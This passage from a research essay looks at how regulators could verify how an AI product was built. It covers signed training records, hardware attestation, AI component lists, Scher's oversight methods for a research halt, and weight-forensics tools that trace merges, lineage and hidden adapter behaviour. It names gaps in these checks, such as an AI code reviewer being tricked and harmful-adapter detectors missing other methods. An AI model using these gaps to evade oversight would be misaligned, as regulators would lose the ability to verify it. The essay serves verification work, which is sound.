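These records can form a chain. A signed fine-tuning record contains the fingerprints of the starting model, the data, any adapter and the resulting model. A signed serving record contains the fingerprint of the model that answered. If that fingerprint matches the resulting model's, the regulator can trace the answer to the fine-tuning that produced the model. An office adapter folded into the model would then appear as a documented step instead of an unexplained mismatch. Chantasantitam and colleagues did not include merging among their operations, but others can add operations to the system. A merge record would need the fingerprints of all the parent models and the result.

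Keeping the records adds a modest amount of time. LoRA fine-tuning of models with four to eight billion weights took at most 2.3% longer than on the same protected machine without the records. A chat of 50 questions took 4 to 11% longer, with most of the added time spent fingerprinting the model. Fingerprinting an eight-billion-weight model took about 27 seconds, and a company could do it once at startup instead of once per chat.

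In principle, signed records suit RL better than re-running does, because the machine can record attempts as the model makes them. But Chantasantitam and colleagues did not test RL. They trained only a very small model from scratch on a single GPU, and left training across several machines to future work. A large pre-training run uses thousands of chips, so for now this approach is much closer to covering an adapter's training than the base model's.

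Signed records also can't rule out other runs. Imamura notes that a developer may have a program audited many times and publish only the favourable certificates, so a certificate shows only the result of one audit, and others may have failed. Similarly, a complete chain of training records shows that the recorded steps took place, but it rules out other steps only if the served product's fingerprints match the end of the chain and the server's report covers everything the product loads.

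The hardware is the most mature part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes NVIDIA's platform as the most mature of this kind aimed at AI, and reports that protecting the link between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with eight billion weights by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. But such hardware is not designed to withstand someone with physical access to it, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the machines that issue certificates. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough for agreements between rival states, and estimate that replacing four million of the chips could cost $120 billion. A domestic regulator could reasonably accept weaker guarantees when dealing with companies that mostly obey the law.

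### A list of every part

None of this evidence is of much use unless the regulator knows which parts to ask about. Software companies already publish ingredient lists, known as software bills of materials, so that customers can find out whether a product contains a component with a known flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies and works with the European Commission, published minimum contents for such a list for AI systems. It includes:

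- every model, database and software tool in the system, and how data flows between them;
- a fingerprint of each model's weights or files;
- each model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from;
- the kinds of training each model had, including pre-training, fine-tuning and RL;
- the datasets behind it.

This list can cover every form of composition. A folded-in adapter or a merge belongs under lineage, though the examples given there are fine-tuning and distillation. A separately loaded adapter can have its own entry and fingerprint. A planner counts as one of the system's models, and the description of data flow would show that it directs the others. Of the methods discussed here, only a component list could describe a planner running on another company's computers.

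The G7 list has a gap, though, as a way to distinguish tools from agents. Under training, it suggests naming the RL method, such as GRPO. Kazakov and Javat used GRPO to teach mathematics and NVIDIA used it to train its planner, so both entries would be the same. The dataset entries might reveal the difference, but an agent's practice environment is not a dataset in the usual sense. The working group also considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements. A regulator using the list to tell tools from agents would have to add what each model practised, which tools it had and what it was rewarded for.

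The list is also only a statement by its author. A digital signature proves who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is complete. An author without access to a file may enter its fingerprint as unknown, and this will be common. A company whose planner calls GPT-5 or Claude over the internet has no way to fingerprint those models, so their providers would have to supply the missing entries.

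Component lists are well established for ordinary software, but the AI version is new and voluntary. It would be most useful together with attestation, in which the servers report what they have loaded. A regulator could then look for loaded components that were missing from the list. Neither the list nor attestation requires new science for a company that serves its product from a few data centres, although nobody has yet demonstrated the two together on a product with adapters and side models.

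### Looking beyond the run

All of these checks depend on a company that declares its product and lets inspectors in. Scher looks at a wider range of methods, with 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research during an international halt. Eight of them concern secret projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of known chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher did not have composition in mind, but several of the methods would apply to it:

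| Method | What it might find | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | An unreported run or merge that staff know about | US rewards for reporting financial crime, over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone has to know and be willing to speak |
| Search warrants and inspections | Notes, files and computers from the work | Short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | No country has ever used that right |
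| Code review by AI | Code that trains, merges or loads parts | Automated checks for bugs and security flaws | Proving that the review is reliable and covers all the code |
| Resident auditors | Work in any part of a company | Inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Outsiders work full-time among company secrets |
| Records open to inspectors | Merges and other steps that involve no training run | Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than an auditor's |
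| Monitoring of requests and outputs | Tool use, however the system acquired it | AI companies' own filters for misuse | Software reads users' requests |

Whistleblower programmes are the easiest to justify. Scher regards them as ready to use, minimally invasive, and among the most effective ways to find secret projects. Rewards come out of penalties, and the American scheme pays 10 to 30% of the money collected. But Baker and colleagues note that the chance of a report depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Hundreds of employees may know about a large pre-training run, while two or three people could train an adapter or merge two models.

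Code review suits composition better than inspecting training runs, because a merge requires code but no training. In Scher's version, an AI would read all the production and research code at the most important organisations and report only possible violations to inspectors, who would not see the rest. This partly answers the objection about trade secrets, but both sides would have to trust the AI reviewer. Scher lists several ways it could fail, including lacking skill or being tricked.

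Keeping records for inspection is less intrusive than reviewing code or placing auditors inside companies. A company would log its code changes, computing jobs and important meetings, and hand over selected records on request. Inspectors could compare these records with the products the company releases. Scher expects this to be easier and more acceptable than using resident auditors. It seems the most proportionate choice for a rule about tools and agents, since an honest company could show how it assembled a product without opening all its work to outsiders.

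The catalogue also includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal devices, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or extending surveillance, and that badly designed ones could leak secrets. Such measures might be proportionate to prevent a catastrophe, but they are much harder to justify for checking whether a booking assistant contains an undeclared adapter.

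Another proposal is to let chips run only models whose fingerprints are on an approved list. A merged model could not run until somebody had approved it, but a planner on an ordinary computer could still direct an approved model. According to Scher, the closest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

Small-scale work is the hardest to find and check. Scher cites an estimate that around half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took fewer than eight top-end chips, or about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, to develop. *AgentLTL*'s run on a desktop machine was about the same size, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. Checking work on that scale could also mean intruding on consumer hardware, which is one reason Baker and colleagues leave it out. When someone merges public models at home, there may be no colleague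 to report it, no auditor and no monitored data centre, so a regulator who comes across the result may have only the weights to examine.

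## Can composition be read from the weights?

Anyone with a model's weight files can usually identify its base model, and can sometimes recover the recipe of a merge almost exactly. Both require having the right models for comparison. It is much harder to tell from the weights what knowledge or skills an added part gave the model.

### Solving for the recipe

Most merged models are weighted sums of their parents, at least approximately, so each weight gives an equation for the parents' shares. Here is a made-up merge of two specialists with only three weights, in ten-thousandths:

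| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +510 | −300 | +195 |
| Web browsing | +500 | −320 | +205 |
| **Merged** | +507 | −306 | +198 |

If the merge contains a share $a$ of the coding model and $1-a$ of the browsing model, then at every weight

$$\text{merged} - \text{browsing} = a\,(\text{coding} - \text{browsing}).$$

Weight 1 gives $7 = 10a$, weight 2 gives $14 = 20a$ and weight 3 gives $-7 = -10a$, so $a = 0.7$ each time. One weight is enough to find the share $a$, and the other two serve as a check. If the model were not a mixture of these two, the three values would almost certainly differ. If a little further training had moved weight 3 to +199, that weight would give $a = 0.6$, and the least-squares fit across all three would be about 0.68.

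A sample of the weights works as well as the whole model, provided it comes from the same positions in every model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), two independent researchers, describe in *modelDNA* a public tool that samples weights this way, taking 32 stretches of 16,384 weights from each matrix it samples. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of 15 GB and takes about two minutes. The stored sample is about 1.5 MB. Unlike a cryptographic fingerprint, the sample changes only slightly when the weights change slightly.

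Subtracting one model from the others, as in the example, is essential with real models. Fine-tuned versions of one base are so alike that a fit to their raw weights produces mostly noise. Subtracting the base leaves the task vectors, which usually point in very different directions. The method also covers task arithmetic if the base counts as a parent. For example, adding two task vectors to the base at a strength of 0.4 gives the same weights as mixing 20% of the base with 40% of each specialist. TIES and DARE treat each weight differently, so a weighted sum describes them only approximately.

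### Published merges as a test

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on merges whose makers had published the recipe. NeuralPipe-7B combines two models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, in proportions that vary by layer. For the attention matrices, the recovered proportions followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999, and the largest error in any layer was 0.048. Monarch-7B combines three models using DARE and TIES. Its published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with a largest error of 0.011.

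Yet the tool labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" instead of calling it a merge. That label depends on how much better a mixture fits than the best single parent:

$$\text{gain} = 1-\frac{\text{error left by the mixture}}{\text{error left by the best single parent}}$$

NeuralPipe-7B had a gain of 0.78. Bin Adil and Aamir require at least 0.30 to call a model a merge, because a second parent always gives the fit more freedom and a model that is not a merge can still reach about 0.25. Monarch-7B reached only 0.219, partly because DARE's random dropping adds noise about as large as the task vectors. The tool can therefore get the proportions right when the parents are known and still fail to show that the model is a merge, which a regulator would usually need to establish first.

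The fit also depends on having the right candidate parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a direct descendant of Monarch-7B, and the fit correctly gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when it was among the candidates. With only more distant ancestors to choose from, the fit gave one grandparent 0.44, which reflects similarity between related models rather than the proportions of a merge. The tool cannot yet suggest candidates itself. Its automatic scan flags a likely merge only when a model matches two different families, but merges that work well almost always stay within one family.

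Bin Adil and Aamir have registered 37 base models and published an inferred family graph of 55 models. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, and more than 60% of them have no listed parent. Samples of a million models would take up about 1.5 terabytes, so storage would not prevent a larger register. It would be harder to obtain samples of specialist models that companies never release.

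Without the missing parent, a merge can look exactly like ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose inspectors have the declared base model $\theta_0$ but not its office-trained copy $\theta'$. An equal merge of the two is

$$\tfrac12\theta_0+\tfrac12\theta' = \theta_0+\tfrac12(\theta'-\theta_0).$$

A single training run that made half the change would give the same weights. The inspectors can see that the model has changed, and by how much, but not whether the developer used training, merging or both. Evidence of a change may be enough to justify asking the developer for an explanation.

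### Finding the family

It is simpler to test for lineage, meaning whether two models share an ancestor. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. They excluded two other models from scoring, one with added layers and one in a compressed format, because they expected the tool to return no result for them. Finding no false matches in 107 pairs is still compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 3%. Even at 1%, checking a million unrelated models against one base would produce 10,000 false matches, so a match found in a large search needs further evidence.

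Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare pairs of matrices inside each layer. One matrix, $W_{in}$, reads the values passing through the model, and the other, $W_{out}$, writes a correction back. Training gives their product $M = W_{out}W_{in}$ a similar pattern along its diagonal in all models of this type, related or not. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove that pattern and keep the rest:

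$$R = M-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal, $d$ is the number of rows and $I$ is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average similarity between the two models' versions of $R$, close to 1 for near relatives and 0 for unrelated models. On small language models with 30 million weights, the scores were:

| Relation to the reference model | Pairs | Average score |
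|---|---|---|
| Stored with fewer digits (quantized) | 6 | 0.999 |
| Adapter folded in | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| 30–70% of weights removed (pruned) | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled from it into new weights | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

Unrelated and distilled models scored at most 0.004, while descendants scored at least 0.855. The test also made no errors on 52 pairs of even smaller networks. Among public models, two close descendants of Llama 2 7B scored above 0.99, and seven independent models of the same shape scored at most 0.0004. Code Llama, which moved much further from Llama 2 in training, scored 0.336.

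The gap is wide, but the formal guarantee is weak because it rests on few reference models. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ unrelated models, a new unrelated model has up to a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding it, or one in eight for the Llama 2 test. The score also doesn't show which model came first, and it can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width.

The high score for folded-in adapters helps trace a product to its base, but the score barely reflects the addition. Inspectors would learn more by subtracting the base model's weights. By the LoRA formula, folding in a rank-16 adapter changes each matrix by a matrix of rank at most 16, apart from rounding, while full fine-tuning has no such limit.

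Thakur and Khoury also mixed small networks with unrelated ones, and the score rose steadily with the reference model's share. But useful merges usually combine siblings, and even siblings left out of the merge would probably score well against the merged model.

### Comparing models of different shapes

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) removes the need for matching shapes when comparing models. It describes each layer by how strongly the layer connects one token to another, using only tokens that all the models share. It then measures the angle between the two models' sets of layers, from 0 for identical models to about 1.571 radians for unrelated ones.

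Ritch first tested the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs assembled by other researchers. A random related pair looked closer than a random unrelated pair 99.1% of the time. At a threshold that allows 1% false matches, the method found 58 of the 60 related pairs. One of the two misses appears to be a labelling error in the test set. The other is Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta cut down from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained further by distillation. On Ritch's own test set, the method found 82 of 83 parent–child pairs at the same false-match rate, or 78 when the unrelated pairs included models from the same company.

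Merged models lie roughly where simple geometry predicts in weight space. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B are about 0.287 apart, and an equal merge of the two was 0.143 to 0.146 from each. Adding the task vector at 1.5 times its full strength put the model 0.430 from the base, about 1.5 times the distance between the two versions.

But distance is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Storing a model's weights in four bits moved it by 0.258, more than the 0.141 for a typical fine-tuned model in Ritch's tests. Long continued pre-training moved models by a median of 1.441, close to the value for unrelated models.

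Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models showed no detectable relation to their labeled parent, and eleven were closer to a different model. Ritch does not conclude that the labels are wrong, but a regulator could reasonably start by asking about these models. Comparing a thousand models of eight billion weights with one another would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting downloads, so a regulator could afford routine comparisons of public models.

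Inspectors who can run a model can also compare its internal computation with another model's. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two models the same 200 prompts and record how far each layer moves the internal values. The resulting trajectory fingerprints correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. One merged model, EvoLLM-JP 7B, scored 0.80 to 0.81 with each of its three parents, compared with an average of 0.25 for unrelated pairs. But all three parents descend from Mistral 7B, and the test did not compare the merged model with any other Mistral descendant, so it is unclear whether the method can distinguish a model's parents from other models with the same ancestor.

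### What did the added part teach?

Even a complete record of a model's lineage doesn't show whether an added component taught it to act. One approach is to look in the weights for signs of particular kinds of training. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a small Llama model and trained classifiers to identify their training goals from the weights. The classifiers made no errors, even between two groups that differed only in their training data, though each test group had just two to five adapters. But a classifier trained to detect harmful adapters made by one method rated every harmful adapter made by another method as healthier than all the harmful ones it was trained on.

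A detector for agentic training could fail in the same way on models trained with an unfamiliar method. The sparsity of RL updates is also an unreliable sign, since it varied widely among the agents that Yuan and colleagues merged.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the mix of training data across categories such as news topics or review ratings. It merges the base model with its fine-tuned version in different proportions and measures, at each point, which kind of sample text would push the weights further towards the fine-tuned model. For GPT-2, the estimated share of each category was off by 10.4 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. For BERT, an older language model, the error was under 5 points. To look for agentic training this way, inspectors would need samples of the kind of data they suspected, and nobody has shown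 that the method works for such data.

Other methods produce labels or short descriptions. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights without running the base model. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) presents an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. These models have the best results so far on a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours.

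In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) set the harder goal of recovering the written instructions behind an adapter, the reverse of what *Skill-to-LoRA* and *LatentSkill* do. For this, they attach the adapter to its base model, then train a small second adapter that makes the combined model write out the instructions. On 37 skills not seen in training, this recovered 39 to 44% of the key instructions. It recovered less than 2% when another skill's adapter was attached, so the text did come from the adapter. Reading the weights without running the model recovered at most about 23%.

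The best of these results came from adapters whose training had stored the document's text. Most adapters learn only from examples of the behaviour, and the method recovered just 1 to 2% of the instructions from adapters trained this way. Those adapters still gave the model about half the benefit of having the full document in its prompt.

### A household test

For adapters trained on behaviour alone, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent ran the model with and without its adapter, looked for differences in its actions and wrote a skill description. They then gave only the description to the original model and tested it on 134 unseen games in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks:

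| What the model had | Games won |
|---|---|
| No help | 25–26% |
| The adapter itself | 81% |
| Description written from the adapter, one session | 58% |
| Description written from a wrong adapter, one session | 52% |
| Description written from the adapter, five rounds of feedback | 65% |
| Description written without an adapter, five rounds of feedback | 67% |

The descriptions written from the adapter recovered 58 to 71% of its benefit. However, an investigator that received feedback on the games did just as well without seeing the adapter. A capable language model can work out most of what a household agent should do, so a description can be useful without describing what this adapter does.

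The pattern of wins supports that reading. The adapter won every game that involved cleaning, heating or cooling something, but none that required two objects. With the descriptions from five rounds of feedback, the model won 35% of the two-object games but lost a quarter or more of the others. An inspector who relied on such a description would misjudge what this adapter can do, even though the description is a plausible account of household skills.

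The method did better with habits that nobody would guess. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters to add a pointless step, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The investigator stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. This could help inspectors find an unusual tool format or a hidden rule, but agentic skill consists mostly of sensible behaviour. The rise in games won from about 25% to 81% is much clearer evidence that the adapter taught the model to act, and inspectors can measure it with an ordinary test.

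### The office agent under inspection

To apply any of this to the office agent, a regulator would need its weights. If the model were public, the regulator could download them. A company that offers its model only online would have to hand over the weights or let inspectors run the tests on its premises. The regulator would also need the declared base model and, to solve for a merge, the office-trained copy.

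With those files, inspectors could trace a folded-in adapter to its base or work out the proportions of a simple merge. Neither method would reveal a planner, because a planner leaves the declared model's weights unchanged. Inspectors could examine the planner's own weights, but only if they knew it existed. Distillation also leaves no link between the teacher's weights and the student's. In Ritch's tests, students were as far from their teachers as unrelated models were.

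Identifying a model's parent does not reveal how the parent was trained. A lineage test could probably connect Goedel-Prover-V2 to Qwen3-32B, but a regulator would still need Alibaba's training records. If the parent is an undisclosed model from another company, the regulator may have no records to request.

The weights also don't show what a developer intended. The same adapter that teaches a model to call software functions could help a chatbot look up the weather or help an agent book train tickets. The two products may differ in their harness, the tools and accounts they can use, and how often they must ask a person before acting.
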